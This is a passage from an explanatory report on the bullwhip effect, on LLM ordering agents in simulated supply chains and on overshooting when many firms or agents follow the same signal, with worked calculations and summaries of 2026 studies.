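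People also make ordering errors. In the Beer Distribution Game, four players each manage one stage of a supply chain, cannot consult each other, and learn about demand only from the neighbouring stage's orders. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) found that orders varied more at each stage further from the customer. It attributed this to misperceptions, particularly players' tendency to forget goods they had already ordered. A player who is 10 cases short and has to wait three weeks for delivery may order 10 cases in each of those weeks and end up with 30.

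Lee and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that some of the swing may be rational, because players do not know the pattern of demand and have good reason to treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. Software that applies the order-up-to rule counts every case on order, so it would remove the error that Sterman found but leave the effect that Lee and colleagues describe. An AI agent that chooses orders without a fixed rule might still make Sterman's error, and might not produce the other effect.

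### What similarity between firms adds

None of the effects described so far requires firms to resemble each other. Under the order-up-to rule, a retailer's order depends only on its own past sales. If a hundred retailers use the same rule and software but have unrelated sales, their orders are also unrelated, and the total is fairly steady. Chen and colleagues show that the formula for one retailer also holds for the total orders of many, however closely their sales are correlated. The rule amplifies any variation in total sales, but it does not make unrelated retailers' orders move together. That requires a common influence, such as a shared change in demand, an error common to all their forecasts, or the ordering calendars, promotions and shortages already described.

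If demand is common to all, using a variety of rules helps surprisingly little. Let all hundred retailers have identical sales and a lead time of two months, with half of them using a four-month average and half a six-month one. The average order is then

1.417 × last month's sales - 0.25 × sales five months ago - 0.167 × sales seven months ago

Squaring the coefficients and adding them gives a bullwhip ratio of 2.10, compared with 2.12 if everyone used five months. Both groups overreact to last month's sales at the same time and in the same direction, and differ only in when they reverse the overreaction. Moving everyone to a ten-month average would lower the ratio far more, even though it would make the retailers identical again.

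Variety matters much more for errors in the forecasts themselves. Suppose each retailer's model adds an error to the five-month average. The error is new each month, is unrelated to sales, and has a quarter of the variance of demand. An error of 10 units raises a two-month target by 20 units, and the target falls by 20 when the error disappears the next month. The order therefore includes an extra L × (this month's error - last month's error). This extra term has a variance of L² × 2 × σ²/4 = 2σ², which raises a single retailer's ratio from 2.12 to 4.12. For a hundred retailers with identical sales, the ratio for total orders is also 4.12 if they share the error, but only 2.14 if their errors are independent, because the extra 2 shrinks to 2/100.

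The first example, with orders of 110 and then 90, follows the same pattern with a lead time of one month. With a lead time of two months, the orders would have been 120 and 80.

The table shows the results for a hundred retailers whose monthly sales have a standard deviation of 20 units and whose models' errors have a standard deviation of 10. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

| Retailers' sales | Model errors | Typical swing in total sales (units) | Typical swing in total orders (units) | Bullwhip ratio |
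|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | None | 2,000 | 2,912 | 2.12 |
| Identical | Independent | 2,000 | 2,926 | 2.14 |
| Identical | Shared | 2,000 | 4,060 | 4.12 |
| Unrelated | None | 200 | 291 | 2.12 |
| Unrelated | Independent | 200 | 406 | 4.12 |
| Unrelated | Shared | 200 | 2,843 | 202 |

Shared errors amplify swings in total orders most, relative to swings in total sales, when the retailers' sales are unrelated. Total sales are then almost steady, but total orders swing fourteen times as much as sales do. Real retailers' sales are partly related, so they fall between this case and one in which all sales move together.

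A retailer could not detect the problem from its own records, because its ratio is 4.12 whether or not its error is shared. Only someone who sees the total, such as the manufacturer, could tell the difference.

These results assume that errors are new every month, which often overstates the swings. Orders respond to changes in the error, so a model that always forecasts 10 units too many leaves each retailer with surplus stock but causes no swings after the first order. With identical sales, if nine-tenths of the shared error carried over from each month to the next, the ratio would be 2.32 instead of 4.12. A lasting fault disrupts orders most in the month it starts or ends, for example when many firms install the same update.

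The high error correlations measured between AI models also cannot be used directly in this calculation, because they include errors caused by events that no model foresaw. Orders depend on the forecast, so the relevant correlation is between the mistakes that models introduce into their forecasts, which may be much lower.

### How large the effect is in practice

Economists used to expect a firm's production to vary less than its sales, the opposite of the bullwhip effect, because changing the pace of production is expensive and the firm can let its stock absorb changes in demand. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) found some support for this in industry-level US data. Wholesale industries amplified changes in demand, but retail industries and most manufacturing industries generally did not.

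Much of the smoothing was seasonal. Of the 75 industries in that study, 61 amplified demand when Cachon and colleagues removed seasonal variation from the data, but only 39 did when it was left in (Bray and Mendelson, 2012, *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*). A toy maker, for example, knows December will be busy and can start building up stock in the summer, so its production varies less over the year than its sales.

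Bray and Mendelson examined quarterly accounts from 4,689 listed US firms between 1974 and 2008 and found that about two-thirds of the firms amplified demand. The variability of orders exceeded that of sales by an average of 15.8% of the variability of demand, with a median of 6.7%. Even if these percentages refer to standard deviations, the average corresponds to a bullwhip ratio of about 1.3, well below the 2.12 in the worked example. The average excess was a third lower in 1995–2008 than in the two decades before.

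In their model, firms amplify changes in demand when having the wrong amount of stock costs more than having the wrong amount of capacity, and smooth them when the reverse is true. A firm that keeps its stock close to target has to vary its production, so it pays for idle capacity in slack periods and outside contractors in busy ones. A firm that keeps production steady has too much stock at some times and too little at others. Products with a long shelf life favour smoothing because surplus stock is cheap to keep. The model also predicts that firms will not amplify changes they can foresee far enough ahead. This fits the data less well, since about 30% of the measured effect came from changes in demand that firms knew about more than three quarters in advance.

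*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked US suppliers with their customers between 1976 and 2009 and estimated a larger average ratio, 1.90. The gap may come partly from what each study measured. Bray and Mendelson compared a firm's purchases with its own sales, while the two-echelon study compared variation at two different firms. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents simulation software for the bullwhip effect, cites a review that covered more than 100 studies and found inconsistent measurement to be a barrier to progress.

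Totals also hide much of the effect. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* reports that weekly orders and sales of individual products showed less amplification when added up across products, locations and weeks. Some of the excess variation in orders evidently cancels, as independent errors do in the table, but a shared error would not cancel across firms. So if similar AI models were making firms err together, one sign would be a rise in the bullwhip ratio for whole industries towards the ratio for individual firms. The large US studies end before 2010, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

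### Sharing sales data and adjusting orders gradually

Retailers can reduce the bullwhip effect by sharing their sales figures with suppliers. Otherwise each stage of the supply chain forecasts from the orders it receives, which the stage below has already distorted. Chen and colleagues show that without sharing, the ratios at successive stages multiply. With L = 2 and p = 5 at each stage, the second stage has a ratio of at least 2.12 × 2.12 = 4.49. The table gives the values calculated from the full orders, not these minimums. If every stage forecasts from customers' actual purchases, the ratio at each stage is given by the original formula with L replaced by the total lead time up to that stage.

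| Orders placed by | Ratio with shared sales data | Ratio without |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 3.88 | 5.12 |
| Manufacturer | 6.28 | 13.52 |

Sharing data halves the manufacturer's ratio but does not bring it close to 1, because each stage still changes its target whenever the forecast changes. Sharing the forecasting model as well can undo part of the benefit. If the wholesaler and the retailer use the same model, with the monthly error described earlier, the error raises both their targets at once. The wholesaler's ratio would be 11.88, compared with 7.88 if the two firms' errors were independent. Firms can benefit from sharing sales data without using the same model.

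Alternatively, a retailer can adjust its orders gradually, for example by ordering the average of last month's order and the full order-up-to amount, which is last month's sales plus the change in the target. In the original example, this lowers the retailer's ratio from 2.12 to about 0.70, so its orders vary less than its sales. When all hundred retailers have identical sales and the same forecast error, gradual adjustment lowers the ratio for their total orders from 4.12 to about 1.03, even though they still use the same model. The improvement is so large because an error that lasts only a month is gone before the retailers have fully acted on it.

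But stock takes longer to recover when a retailer slows down its orders, as *Deepbullwhip* notes. In the example with the shared error, the retailer's stock would typically miss its target by about 20 units after each order, as much as its monthly sales vary, so it would have to keep more safety stock or run out more often. The retailer bears that cost while much of the benefit goes to the manufacturer, so few retailers are likely to slow down their orders unless the manufacturer gives them a reason to.

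## AI agents that place orders in supply chains

An LLM agent can order stock without a formula such as the order-up-to rule. In each period it reads a description of the firm's stock, unfilled orders and latest deliveries, and replies with a quantity to buy. It may not count the goods already on order, and it may give different answers to the same description. Three studies from 2026 put such agents in charge of whole supply chains.

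### Agents and students in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had four LLM agents play the beer game as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. In the game, a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. They compared the agents' costs with those of student teams from 12 cohorts at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total.

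The best configuration was a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with a spending limit and access to customer demand. (An appendix table labels the model Qwen2.5 3B.) It cost 652 on average over 20 weeks, 80% less than the student teams' average of 3,207. A few teams did very badly, so that average overstates the agents' advantage. Compared with the median team's cost of 1,735, the saving is 62%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with no limit or extra data, cost 2,142, a third less than the average team but more than the median one.

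Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same customer demand and instructions every time. The table's last column shows the standard deviation of the total cost as a percentage of its average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
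| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A firm that tried GPT-5 mini once might see a cost near the average or more than twice the average, even under the same market conditions.

### Why small differences grow

The ordinary bullwhip ratio measures how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues instead measured how much the order at one stage in one week, such as the distributor's order in week 15, varied across the 30 runs. They call the growth of this variation the agent bullwhip. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's more still. The differences also grew over time at each stage, because an early difference changes the stock and unfilled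 orders that the agent reads about in later weeks. Orders varied between runs even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how this can happen. Suppose every agent follows the order-up-to rule but adds a random error, with variance σ², to its target each week. The error raises one order and lowers the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² between runs. Each later stage adds 2σ² of its own and multiplies the variance it receives by at least

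Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 - λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest week. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The variance at the factory is then at least 2σ² × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³), which is about 56σ², or 28 times the retailer's.

The standard remedy for random answers is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common reply. Long and colleagues let the agents choose each order by a vote among 10 replies, and then among 100, but the orders varied about as much as before and extreme orders persisted. They argue that the model has no stable ordering rule. It overreacts to unfilled orders and overlooks goods already on the way, and a vote among flawed answers reproduces the flaw. This explains the high costs better than the variation, since a model that always made the same mistake would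 place the same order in every run. The simplified model doesn't explain the persistent variation either, because it predicts that a vote that halved σ² would halve the variation at every stage. Perhaps two different orders were often almost equally popular, so that even a vote among 100 replies could select either one.

### Order limits, shared data and training

A spending limit worked better than voting. In the 20-week game it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen. In the longer game, where extreme orders had more time to raise costs, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The limit prevents an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order, which the agent at the next stage would mistake for demand.

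A cap is hard to set because a low one stops a firm from responding to real growth, while a high one has little effect. Long and colleagues capped spending at twice total customer demand, but they knew that demand in advance, and a real firm would not. In another simulated chain, built by Amar and described below, no order could exceed 60 units, although customers bought about 12 per period. Together with limits on cash and capacity, this cap blocked only 9 of 864 decisions, and orders still swung wildly.

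Costs also fell when all four agents could see what customers had bought that week, by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Data on other firms' stock and goods in transit often made the bullwhip effect worse. The agents were also sensitive to how their instructions were worded. Telling them to minimise a weighted average of holding and backlog costs, instead of total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. Long and colleagues call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their figures Qwen's cost rose by 70%, from 728 to 1,236. A software supplier that reworded its instructions could therefore change all its customers' orders at once.

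The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding actions that lead to good results. Long and colleagues ran groups of simulated games with randomly drawn demand and compared each agent's later costs with those of the same agent in the other games. They then adjusted the model to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. As the table shows, this cut Qwen's average cost by 40% and halved the variation between runs. They tested the trained model on only one pattern of demand, the beer game's usual jump from 4 cases to 8.

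In this successful version, all four stages trained a single model together. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. They attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide information. But the successful version also based each agent's reward on its own costs, so pooling four firms' experience in one model seems to account for much of the benefit. If so, the best way to make the agents less erratic requires trading partners to use the same model.

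### How agents respond to a public warning

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) studies a supply chain in which every firm receives the same warnings. An overseas factory ships through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Customers buy an average of 4 units a day. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port, and on day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19, and the importer misses 12 units of deliveries.

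The expected loss under the first warning is half of 12, or 6 units, so the importer could simply add 6 units to its target stock. Joo and colleagues tested fixed rules on 1,000 sequences of customer demand and found that adding 3 units, at the importer alone, worked best. This lowered the chain's expected cost by 6.3, compared with the typhoon's expected cost of 57.7. When every firm added the full 6 units, the warning raised costs by 62.8, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before it lost its supply.

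Joo and colleagues then ran the chain with four current models, on ten demand sequences and six combinations of warning and outcome. For the runs with an update that the storm was approaching, the table's second column compares the chain's extra orders with those of a chain whose importer adds the full expected loss to its orders.

| Model running all four firms | Extra orders relative to the simple rule | Change in expected cost due to the warning | Demand sequences on which cost rose |
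|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | +17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | +26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | +62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | +169 | 10 of 10 |

Chance could explain the increases for the two OpenAI models, but not those for Anthropic's two Claude models. Even when the port did close, no model's supply chain gained on average. Joo and colleagues similarly report that in *ShortageSim* (2025), a simulation of drug shortages, early alerts more than doubled stockpiling by LLM buyers, while total supply hardly changed.

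Sonnet's chain had the largest losses, although it did not order the most. Its importer ordered more while the port was closed and nothing could arrive, and its wholesaler emptied the importer's stock. Given how strongly they responded to a gap in stock, Sonnet's agents gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight they should have, compared with 34% for the people in Sterman's beer game. The other three models gave them 47% to 90%. At least one current model therefore makes the human error of forgetting goods on order, but not all of them do.

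In normal weather, all four models had average bullwhip ratios below 1 at every stage. Three models still had ratios below 1 with the warning and a closed port, but their costs rose. A few days of extra orders add little to a variance measured over 40 days, so a firm that monitored only the bullwhip ratio would have missed the problem.

Ten demand sequences are too few to detect small effects, and all of them used the same typhoon, the same instructions and a low setting for how long the models reason. The evidence that current models can overreact to a warning is fairly solid for Opus and Sonnet, but the ranking of the models may be unreliable.

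### A disrupted chain played twice

Small models did far worse in a pilot by Amar (2026) that used *MANGO Arena*, an open-source test based on a classroom game. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each ran a four-company chain for 12 periods. Each model played six games, covering three demand sequences with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The average bullwhip ratio ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. An order-up-to rule gave ratios of 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier.

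Much of the variation came from ordering in batches. A typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although orders had no fixed cost that could have justified waiting.

Amar replayed two models' games with the same demand and settings. In one game with the fire, Luna's supplier had a ratio of 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. In the second round, Luna's factory amplified demand about six times as much with the fire as without it, but in the first round the fire made almost no difference. The first round also had a software fault that recorded an order of zero when a model returned no answer, which happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. In both rounds, both models amplified demand at every stage, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the order-up-to rule did.

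It is unclear why Joo's agents ordered so smoothly and Amar's did not. Joo and colleagues used larger models, told them the exact distribution of demand and asked them to minimise the whole chain's cost, whereas Amar's agents tried to improve their own company's score. Any of these differences could have contributed.

### What data from real firms can show

Few studies have looked at whether AI changes the bullwhip effect in real firms. *Does AI Innovative Development Alleviates Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains?* (Chen, Zhou and Dong, 2026) uses data on listed Chinese firms from 2010 to 2023. It finds that the AI pilot zones the government set up in some cities from 2019 reduced the bullwhip effect. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among firms in the zones with the change among firms elsewhere. For example, if the bullwhip ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.3 in the zones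 and from 1.6 to 1.5 elsewhere, the estimated reduction would be 0.2. This is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the zones, which is a strong assumption because the years include the pandemic and cities had to meet criteria to get a zone. The zones also brought computing resources and data as well as AI, so the result describes the effect of the whole package of support.

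The American evidence is less direct. UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* describes a 2025 working paper by Miao, Tang and colleagues on 239 US manufacturers and 796 of their suppliers. When manufacturers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, their suppliers tended to sell and replace their stock more often. Steadier orders from the manufacturer could cause this, but so could a supplier's decision to hold less stock.

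Both studies face a selection problem because firms are not assigned AI at random. McElheran and colleagues (2026) find that management practices affect both whether US manufacturers use AI and how much they benefit. Good management may lead a firm both to adopt AI early and to keep its orders steady, which would make AI look more stabilizing than it is. The bias can also go the other way if firms buy AI because their orders are erratic.

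One solution is an instrumental variable, something that affects a firm's performance only by making it more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues (2025) applied this method to US Census data in an earlier version of their work and found that, between 2017 and 2021, AI hurt performance at first and growth followed. A study that follows firms for only a year or two could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a longer one. McElheran and colleagues measured business performance, not orders. Trading partners may also adopt AI together, which would make it hard to separate the effect of one firm's AI from that of its partners'. Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) argue in *Publishing to Coordinate* that a firm's published AI research encourages its suppliers to adopt AI too.

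Even a study without these problems could find that AI lowered the bullwhip ratio at every firm when the total orders a manufacturer received had become less stable, because a single firm's ratio does not capture errors that firms share.

### Many firms with one model and one supplier

Long, Joo and Amar all simulated chains with one firm at each stage. None of them tested competing retailers that use the same model and buy from the same manufacturer. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) covers both competition between firms and the beer game, but in separate experiments.

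What would happen depends on whether the agents are erratic or consistent. Imagine running one agent many times in the same situation. Its average order may be too high or too low, and individual orders scatter around that average. Let C be the variance of the average error across situations and E the variance of the scatter. If a hundred retailers in the same situation each run their own copy of the model, they share the first part but not the second, so the correlation between two retailers' errors is

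ρ = C / (C + E)

If C is 20 and E is 80, each retailer's typical error is 10 units and the typical error in the total order is 456 units, as in the earlier table for ρ = 0.2. If better training then removed all the scatter, each retailer's typical error would fall by more than half, to 4.5 units, but the error in the total would fall only to 447. If the training also doubled C to 40, each retailer's typical error would be 6.3 units, still lower than at the start, but the error in the total would rise to 632. The reinforcement learning that Long and colleagues tested lowered the average cost as well as the variation, so it probably reduced the shared part too, though their experiment can't show by how much.

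The typhoon results suggest that the shared part can be large. Joo and colleagues' ten demand sequences are similar to ten firms with unrelated customers, and the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains ordered more extra stock than the simple rule in all ten. Ten importers using Opus would have ordered a total of about 155 extra units within five days of an approaching storm, compared with 80 under the rule. If five of the ten had used Sol instead, the total would have been about 124 units, and if those five had used Terra, about 98. The simulated factory had unlimited capacity, so the effects of a shortage remain unknown.

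Erratic agents can also cause harm. Their errors cancel out only when a supplier receives orders from many firms, so a factory that supplies a single distributor receives that distributor's errors in full. A supplier near full capacity also cannot offset one customer's excess order against another's low order later in the month. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) gives an example without AI in which a customer, short of goods from one supplier, inflates its order to a second, raising the second supplier's total orders from 20 units to 30. The second supplier can deliver only 22.5 units, so another of its customers, which had no dealings with the first supplier, receives 7.5 units instead of 10.

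The closest available experiment tested how AI agents choose carriers rather than how they place orders. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 LLM agents each send one load a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers with limited capacity. On the first day, the same carrier was the most common first choice for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and with OpenAI's it attracted up to 38 of the 50 requests. Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect. Over time, full lorries and rising prices led the agents to spread their loads across more carriers, and the share of first choices going to the top three fell from 79% to 42%.

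But those agents could only choose a carrier for a single load each, so total demand could not vary. Testing the risk to a manufacturer would require retailers that choose how much to order, share a supplier with limited capacity and react to late deliveries. The retailers would all use the same model in some games and a mix of models in others. Amar's replays suggest that each game would also need to be repeated many times.

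## Overshooting when many firms follow the same signal

A port with short queues is a good choice for a shipper only if few other shippers choose it. When many firms respond to the same information about limited capacity, they can overcrowd the places that had room and leave the previously busy ones underused. This can happen even if every firm reads the information correctly, because each acts as if no other firm had seen it.

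### A simple loop

Suppose shippers divide their loads between two ports of equal size, and each week they favour the port that was cheaper the week before. Call the number of loads above an even share at the first port its deviation. Extra loads raise that port's price, shippers switch away, and the next deviation has the opposite sign:

Next deviation = -g × current deviation

Here g is the loop gain, the size of the change that one unit of deviation causes in the next round. It rises with the number of shippers that watch the price and how strongly each responds. With g = 0.8, a surplus of 10 loads becomes a shortfall of 8, then a surplus of 6.4, and the imbalance eventually disappears. With g = 1.2, the swings grow until the shippers change their rule or run out of loads to move. Each response in this loop reverses the last deviation, whereas in a market sell-off a fall in price can cause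 selling that lowers the price further.

If a random half of the shippers reconsiders each week while the other half repeats its last choice, and g = 1.2, the half that repeats preserves 0.5 of the old deviation and the half that reconsiders adds -0.6 of it. The multiplier is therefore -0.1.

| Week | g = 0.8, all adjust | g = 1.2, all adjust | g = 1.2, half adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
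| 1 | -8 | -12 | -1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | -5.1 | -17.3 | -0.01 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 20.7 | 0.001 |

Staggering works because the shippers who stay put offset the overreaction of those who move, and the next group to decide sees prices that already reflect the first group's move. If a share a of the shippers adjusts each week, the multiplier is 1 - a(1 + g), and the swings die out as long as a is below 2/(1 + g). That limit is about 91% at g = 1.2 but only 50% at g = 3, so staggering that works when few firms follow the signal can fail once most of them do.

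Too much staggering also slows the correction. If only one shipper in twenty adjusts each week, a surplus takes about six weeks to halve, and some shippers keep using the crowded port while the other has room.

### El Farol and the minority game

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) considers what happens when people use different forecasting rules. In its example, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar, named after El Farol in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in earlier weeks. If everyone shares a forecast, their response to it makes it wrong. Suppose 35 people came last week and everyone expects the same number this week. All 100 will go. The next week nobody will, and the week after that all 100 will go again.

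In his simulations, Arthur gave each person several forecasting rules, chosen at random from a pool of several dozen, such as last week's attendance, the average of the last four weeks or the trend over eight. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it averaged 60. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, and that would favour the rules that had predicted low attendance. Simple rules were enough to produce this average, as long as their predictions differed.

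The minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, shows how much disagreement is enough. In the version set out in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997), an odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. Players see only which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every history. Each player receives a few random strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

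In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo found that the size of the swings, relative to the number of players N, depends almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N. When players had two strategies each, the swings were smallest at a ratio of about 0.5, and the players did better there than if they had all tossed coins. At much higher ratios, they did about as well as if they had tossed coins. At low ratios, the swings were far larger than coin tosses would produce.

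The large swings occur because many players respond to the same result in the same way. When a particular history first appears, the players split about evenly, and one side, say A, happens to win. Every strategy that recommended A gains a point. The next time that history appears, anyone with at least one such strategy tends to use it. With two random strategies each, that is about three-quarters of the players, so A is crowded and loses. With 1,001 players, about 250 more than half choose A. If each player tossed a coin instead, the number choosing A would typically differ from half by about 16.

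When m is 1, only four different strategies exist, so a thousand players must duplicate one another's strategies, even though each has a private set and none copies the others. Firms that choose their own settings could have the same problem if all their systems respond to a few common signals.

Copying successful players can also destroy variety. In one version of the game, Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. Exact copies filled the population with clones, and the result was "tremendous waste". The swings shrank over time when they instead changed one of each copy's strategies at random.

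### Language models in the minority game

The classic players pick mechanically from a fixed list, but an LLM could in principle infer that the others see the same history and avoid the obvious choice. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this with 11 agents, some running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest its smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record, and it gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. The last column of the table shows the variance of the difference between the two sides, relative to the variance if every agent tossed a coin.

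| Pro agents out of 11 | Pro's advantage over Flash-Lite (points per round) | Swings (coin tosses = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | -0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | -0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | -0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | – | 2.59 |

The better model helped only when a single agent had it, and even that advantage could have been due to chance. With six Pro agents, the advantage had clearly reversed. Three rounds of history allow eight possible histories. The ratio of histories to players was therefore 8 to 11, or 0.73, and at that ratio Savit and colleagues' players would have done better than coin-tossers. A shortage of information therefore probably didn't cause the large swings. The Pro agents tended to make the same choice when they saw the same history.

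The correlation between the agents' choices was modest, at 0.16 when all 11 ran Pro. But the variance of a total grows with 1 + (N - 1)ρ, the same expression that determines the effective number of forecasters. This factor is 2.6 for 11 agents and would be 16.8 for a hundred agents with the same correlation.

Chong and colleagues also derive the point at which the advantage should vanish. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards one side with probability 0.5 + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of the agents is strong, the weaker agents' pull on the total is 2ε(1 - f) per agent and the stronger agents' pull is (2q - 1)f. The two are equal at

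f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q - 1)

Beyond that share, the side the stronger agents choose becomes the crowded one. With the measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, f* is 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The advantage disappeared at about 0.13, which is close, but with so few rounds the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

Giving each of six Pro agents a private random number every round, to use or ignore, lowered the swings from 1.60 to 1.06. This might have had the same effect as staggering, but few choices followed the number, and Pro still lost to Flash-Lite. The paper's theory also implies that no fixed amount of randomness is enough, because each agent has to randomise more often as more agents run the same model, just as a smaller share of shippers can safely move at once when g is higher.

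The experiment used one pair of models and one to three games per setting, so the reversal with six agents is more believable than the exact threshold. The reversal is consistent with *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), in which Mori and Johnson found that LLM agents in a similar game coordinated no better than people or simple baselines. However, the groups in that study had only three or four agents.

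### Electricity users and batteries

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and many users can now respond to the price within minutes. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid operator that sets the next price from the last period's demand, and consumers who adjust their use to that price. A high price reduces consumption, the operator responds with a low price, and consumption jumps.

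Near the balance point, this is the same loop as in the ports example, and g is the price elasticity of demand divided by the price elasticity of supply. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. Suppose a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by 6%, and producers cut output by 5% for every 10% fall in price. For output to match the lower consumption, the next price has to fall by 12%, so g is 1.2. Batteries and flexible factories are useful because they make demand more elastic, but this also raises g.

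Roozbehani and colleagues simulated a day in a market that set a new price every five minutes. When more than 90% of ordinary demand faced that price, the market was about 51 times as volatile as it was without real-time pricing. In another simulation, about 30% of demand faced the price, and volatility rose by a factor of 2.3. The two markets also had different costs, but when they held costs fixed, volatility still increased with the share of demand that faced the price. They conclude that a small share does little harm.

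The operator could calm small disturbances with better forecasts, based on demand in several past periods instead of one. But once the elasticity ratio exceeded 1.05, these forecasts no longer calmed the market from every starting point. They used past demand, while the instability came from how consumers would react to the next price.

These are simulations, but some grid operators publish a common signal and invite firms to act on it. According to TenneT's *Balancing markets*, the Dutch grid operator publishes real-time prices for imbalances between supply and demand. Firms responsible for balancing their own customers and power plants can deliberately depart from their schedules when this helps the grid and earns them money. Doucet (2023) reports that the Netherlands and Belgium need less reserve power as a result, so the measured effect of the shared signal so far is faster adjustment.

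When too many firms respond to a grid shortage at once, they can turn it into a surplus. If the grid is 100 megawatts short and ten battery owners can each supply 30 megawatts, four of them are enough to close the gap. If all ten respond to the same price, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 megawatts. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) models two firms that learn from experience whether to respond. It reports that even under idealised conditions, a significant fraction of the games ended with the firms overcorrecting and creating an imbalance in the opposite direction.

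The Dutch pricing rules try to prevent this overshooting. Normally one price applies to both surpluses and shortages, which rewards firms for helping to reduce the imbalance. According to Doucet, the Dutch scheme can switch to two separate prices, which limits these responses and helps to avoid reversing the imbalance. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) weighs the extra flexibility that near-real-time prices could bring against the risk of overreaction.

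### Drivers and landlords with a common adviser

Suppose a navigation app detects a jam on a motorway, and a nearby side road has room for 300 cars. If the app sends all 1,000 of its drivers that way, the side road jams too, and the app may not detect this until the first cars have crawled through. It then sends everyone back. Because the drivers all rely on the same estimate of travel times, traffic should oscillate between the two roads. This is a deduction, not a measurement from real roads, where many drivers ignore the advice and so unintentionally stagger the response. Software can also give different customers different advice, whereas a price is the same for everyone. The app could therefore prevent the problem by using its record of the advice it has given to send only 300 drivers down the side road. Two competing apps that each sent 300 would still overfill it.

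Landlords who use the same rent-setting software also share an adviser, but unlike drivers, who lose when others take the same road, a landlord who raises rents gains if competitors do too, because tenants then have fewer cheap flats to move to. Advice designed to benefit all customers as a group would therefore spread drivers out but push rents up.

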